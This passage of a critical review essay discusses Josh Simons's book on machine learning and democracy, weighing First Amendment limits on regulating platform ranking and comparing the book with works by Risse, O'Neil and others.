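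### Free-speech limits in the United States

American law also limits the proposal, though neither Hu nor Klikauer raises this constraint. Huq mostly sets the First Amendment aside to ask what kind of platform would be desirable.

Simons and Ghosh are encouraged by the Supreme Court's description of social media as "the modern public square". The phrase comes from *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The ruling restrained a state government and gave it no authority over social media companies.

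*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which came after the book, is a more direct obstacle. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final decision on either law. But the majority, relying on earlier cases about newspapers, said that a company expresses itself when it applies its own content standards to a feed, and that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of views. Simons and Ghosh had also compared ranking algorithms to an editor laying out a front page, to argue for public oversight, but in an American court that comparison helps Facebook.

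If Congress required Facebook to rank posts as a citizens' jury directed, the company could argue that the government was still compelling its speech. The distinction between citizens and officials, which is so important to Simons's theory, might make little legal difference. Purely advisory juries would be easier to defend in court, but they are also the most open to Hu's doubt about strength. The majority left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, so courts may uphold some rules on ranking.

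Rules about ownership and corporate structure may have better prospects. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. Huq thinks the decision suggests that control of this kind raises only weak First Amendment concerns, and says that applying it broadly could permit extensive state control of platforms. That would help Simons's firewalls and merger rules. But the Court based its decision on a foreign adversary's access to Americans' data and stressed that the ruling was narrow.

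Even the transparency duties are legally vulnerable. In September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not force platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Simons and Ghosh had written that Facebook and Google could "relatively easily" explain how they rank and remove content.

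## Method, scope and comparison with other books

Simons's plan for Facebook and Google is specific enough that a lawyer can say which parts an American court might strike down. Philosophers who write about technology often engage less closely with the law. In a 2025 review article, Jake Stone compares the book with a much broader one by the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse and prefers Simons's method.

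### Two ways to write about technology

In *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, Risse (2023) asks how digital technology might change the basic practices and ideas of politics. He works in the liberal-egalitarian tradition, which tries to combine individual freedom with a fair distribution of what a society has. Its central figure is the American philosopher John Rawls. On the publisher's page, Michael Schefczyk of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology says this tradition "has by and large ignored the political nature of technology". His comment is an endorsement and therefore favorable to the book, but it does describe the gap Risse wants to fill.

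In *Hyperconnectivity and Its Discontents*, a 2024 review of books by Risse and another author, Kehlenbach describes Risse's eleven chapters as wide-ranging. They cover subjects including deepfakes, surveillance, the ownership of data and the moral status of AI. Risse approaches these through Rawls's idea of public reason, under which people with very different beliefs should settle political questions by giving reasons that others could accept. He also proposes a new generation of human rights, covering what people can know and what others can know about them.

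Simons and Risse differ in method most clearly on citizen participation, which both support. Risse's new rights include a right to take part in designing technical systems. Simons's 2020 paper with Ghosh also suggests how citizens might do this, through juries and monthly assemblies. A legislator could start drafting from that proposal, and a critic can object that the assemblies might have no binding power or that the First Amendment is an obstacle. A general right to participate is harder to criticize, because little follows from it until someone says who takes part and what happens to their decisions.

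Risse goes further than Simons on other questions, including who should control data. He calls data a "social fact", something no individual's actions produce alone, rather than property, labour or the new oil, and thinks society at large should manage them. The 2020 paper proposes letting regulators demand the data a company used to train a model, but that power would not settle whether Facebook should own the data.

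In his abstract, Stone says Simons grounds his analysis in the economic, legal and technical features of ranking and automated decisions. He recommends this approach if readers want political philosophy to guide how technology becomes part of common life. Eggert (2025), whose review has the same title as Risse's book, *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, thinks Risse's deeper concern is with the ambitions of political philosophy itself. A book with that aim could succeed even if it guided regulators poorly.

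Stone is well qualified to make the comparison. MINT Lab's *Jake Stone* describes him as a doctoral candidate in philosophy at the Australian National University with degrees in law and data science, which is close to the mix of knowledge Simons's method requires. He is also a sympathetic reader. In another paper, listed on PhilPeople, he complains that writers on automated decisions have concentrated on fairness and said too little about why the people in control are entitled to decide at all, which is largely the subject of Simons's book.

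Kehlenbach's criticism of Risse gives some independent support for Stone's preference, although Kehlenbach doesn't discuss Simons. Risse imagines a future in which general AI develops slowly and people have to recognize AI systems as new beings with moral claims. He expects this to change how people understand life. Kehlenbach asks why public reason would survive such an upheaval well enough to manage it, and accuses Risse of technological determinism, the view that technology develops independently of society, which can only adapt. Simons mostly avoids this problem because his argument begins with people choosing what a model should predict, though Hu points out that he sometimes writes as if the tools themselves were the threat.

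Simons's method also has drawbacks. Kehlenbach warns that technology changes faster than scholars can write about it, and notes that Risse devotes space to Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, which had nearly collapsed by the time Risse's book reached readers. Simons runs the same risk, and probably a greater one, because he argues from the workings of PageRank and the newsfeed. OpenAI released ChatGPT about six weeks before his hardcover came out. A chatbot composes an answer instead of ranking other people's pages, so a duty to explain how ranking works would need rewriting to cover it. The argument about design choices would carry over more easily, since a company still has to decide what its chatbot should say and refuse to say. Arif, Hu and Klikauer all wrote after ChatGPT appeared, but none of them discusses how well the book's arguments apply to it.

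Readers also can't learn much about the moral status of machines from a study of ranking and scoring. Kehlenbach treats talk of general AI mainly as a distraction or marketing. AI has advanced so far since 2024 that this dismissal is now much harder to defend, and Risse's longer-range questions look more worthwhile than they did when Kehlenbach wrote.

### What Simons adds to O'Neil, Noble and Benjamin

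Hu makes a different comparison. She opens her Boston Review essay with what she calls a "new common sense" about the dangers of predictive algorithms, which she credits to four scholars: Eubanks; Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016); Safiya Noble, whose *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) is about racism in search results; and Ruha Benjamin, the sociologist who wrote *Race After Technology* (2019).

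According to Hu, these scholars showed that predictive tools increasingly govern people's lives without public accountability, and often without the public's knowledge. The tools reproduce bias, distort institutions' aims, and leave less room for discretion and for reasoning that can't be quantified. Choices that look technical reflect the values of the people who make them, who are mostly white men working for profit-driven companies. Hu considers this work an essential answer to enthusiasts such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who promises that AI will "make everything we care about better". But she thinks it has also encouraged a deep suspicion of the technology itself, which makes it hard to ask whether an algorithm might improve on a bad human system.

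Hu thinks Simons helps with that question. Simons's theory of why machine learning is political covers both the distribution of benefits and burdens, as in criminal sentencing, and the distribution of information, as in Google's search results. He argues against the view that the inner workings of private companies are none of the public's business. He also wants more than oversight by experts, and says that a democratic framework must "embed forms of participatory decision-making every step of the way".

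This is a fair account of what is new in the book, most of which concerns what democracies should do. The diagnosis is less original. O'Neil had already identified opacity, scale and damage as the marks of a dangerous model, and Simons's claim that machine learning amplifies and obscures power is close to the first two. Klikauer quotes the phrases "pernicious feedback loop" and "justifies more policing" from the same page of Simons's book. Both appear in O'Neil's discussion of predictive policing, so Simons is presumably quoting her there. Only the hopeful part of the diagnosis, about bringing an institution's unstated goals into the open, is less familiar.

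In the abstract of his dissertation, which has the same title as the book, Simons says that debates about algorithmic fairness and about regulating Facebook and Google are too often disconnected, and he promises to bring them together. That is a reasonable claim to originality even if every case in the book is familiar. Whether he succeeds depends on how well the two halves of the book fit together, which is also the issue in the complaints about scope and theory.

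### Arif on the title

Arif would have liked a title that made the focus on Facebook and Google clearer, but her description of the contents is a little unfair. She herself cites examples from the child welfare office, criminal justice and COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Going by the page numbers she and Klikauer give, Simons discusses the AI Equality Act around page 103 and has reached his conclusion by page 221, so the chapters on the two companies take up about half of the text. Facebook's advertising system also appears in the first half, however, which supports Arif's point.

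The dissertation abstract also suggests that Simons never meant to write the book Arif expected. In it, he says he will not explore the impact of technology on democracy, but will ask what pursuing a healthy democracy should mean for how people govern technology. Arif is partly faulting him for omitting a subject he had deliberately set aside. However, a reader in a bookshop sees only the cover, where the subtitle refers to "the Age of AI", although Simons prefers "machine learning" as a narrower and clearer term.

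Stone's case for a narrow scope is a good answer to anyone who thinks the book should have covered more. But it doesn't justify the title, and Simons could have chosen a different one while keeping the same method.

Arif also suggests that readers start with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the dangers of machines that far surpass human intelligence. This is odd advice, because Simons writes about bail decisions and newsfeeds. O'Neil or Eubanks would prepare readers better for his book, and Bostrom would be more useful before reading Risse.

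Arif, Hu and Klikauer all miss a more serious limit of scope. Simons says the two companies shape "the public spheres of democracy across the world", but he takes his main legal model, the public utility, from American history. Most of Facebook's users live outside the United States. If an American assembly told the company how to rank posts, its decision could change what people read in Islamabad, where Arif works. Those people would have had no part in the decision, which looks like domination by Simons's own standard. If each country had its own assembly, the company would have to run many different newsfeeds, and some governments would want to control the assemblies. Simons starts his theory from citizens who share a common life, so he needs to address how it applies to a company that operates across many such communities.

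### Klikauer on familiar cases and missing theory

Klikauer objects to the book's familiar cases, which include racism in policing and Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used the personal data of millions of Facebook users in political campaigns. Readers of O'Neil and Eubanks will probably agree with him.

An author who works the way Stone recommends needs cases with plenty of public detail, and those tend to be the famous ones. Hu could dispute Simons's account of the Allegheny screening tool because so much about it was already on record, whereas an obscure system that only Simons had studied would have been harder to check. Reusing a famous case is a fault only where Simons takes nothing new from it. That is more likely to be true of Cambridge Analytica, which journalists had covered exhaustively by 2023, than of Allegheny County.

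Klikauer's other complaint is that the theory is undeveloped, which depends on what one expects from such a theory. In his dissertation abstract, Simons uses the phrase "a political theory of machine learning" to mean something fairly modest, an accessible and systematic account of what these technologies are, why they are political and how to regulate the institutions that use them. The book's chapters cover those subjects, so Klikauer is too harsh by Simons's own definition.

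Klikauer may want general principles that readers could apply to systems Simons never mentions. Hu explains why these are hard to supply. Political theory tries to reach general conclusions, she writes, but algorithms do nothing on their own, so a theorist has to look at how a particular institution uses them. The closer the theorist looks, the less the conclusions apply elsewhere. Simons accepts this when he says that political equality is "political all the way down". The complete set of principles Klikauer seems to want would be hard to reconcile with that view.

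Arif points to an idea that does connect the two halves of the book, the gap Simons finds between explaining how a model works and justifying its use. Allegheny County can explain which records raise a family's score, and Google can explain in general terms why one site ranks above another. Neither explanation gives the people affected a reason why the institution should decide this way.

Simons still doesn't explain how much say citizens should have in each institution. If participation belongs at every step, it isn't obvious why Facebook should convene regular citizens' juries while Allegheny County mainly has to show that it has made reasonable efforts against inequality. Simons could reply that the county already answers to elected officials, but parents under investigation can't escape the county as easily as users can leave Facebook, and few of them could swing a local election. His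 principle that responsibilities vary between institutions allows for different treatment, but it doesn't explain why Facebook should have to offer more participation than the county.
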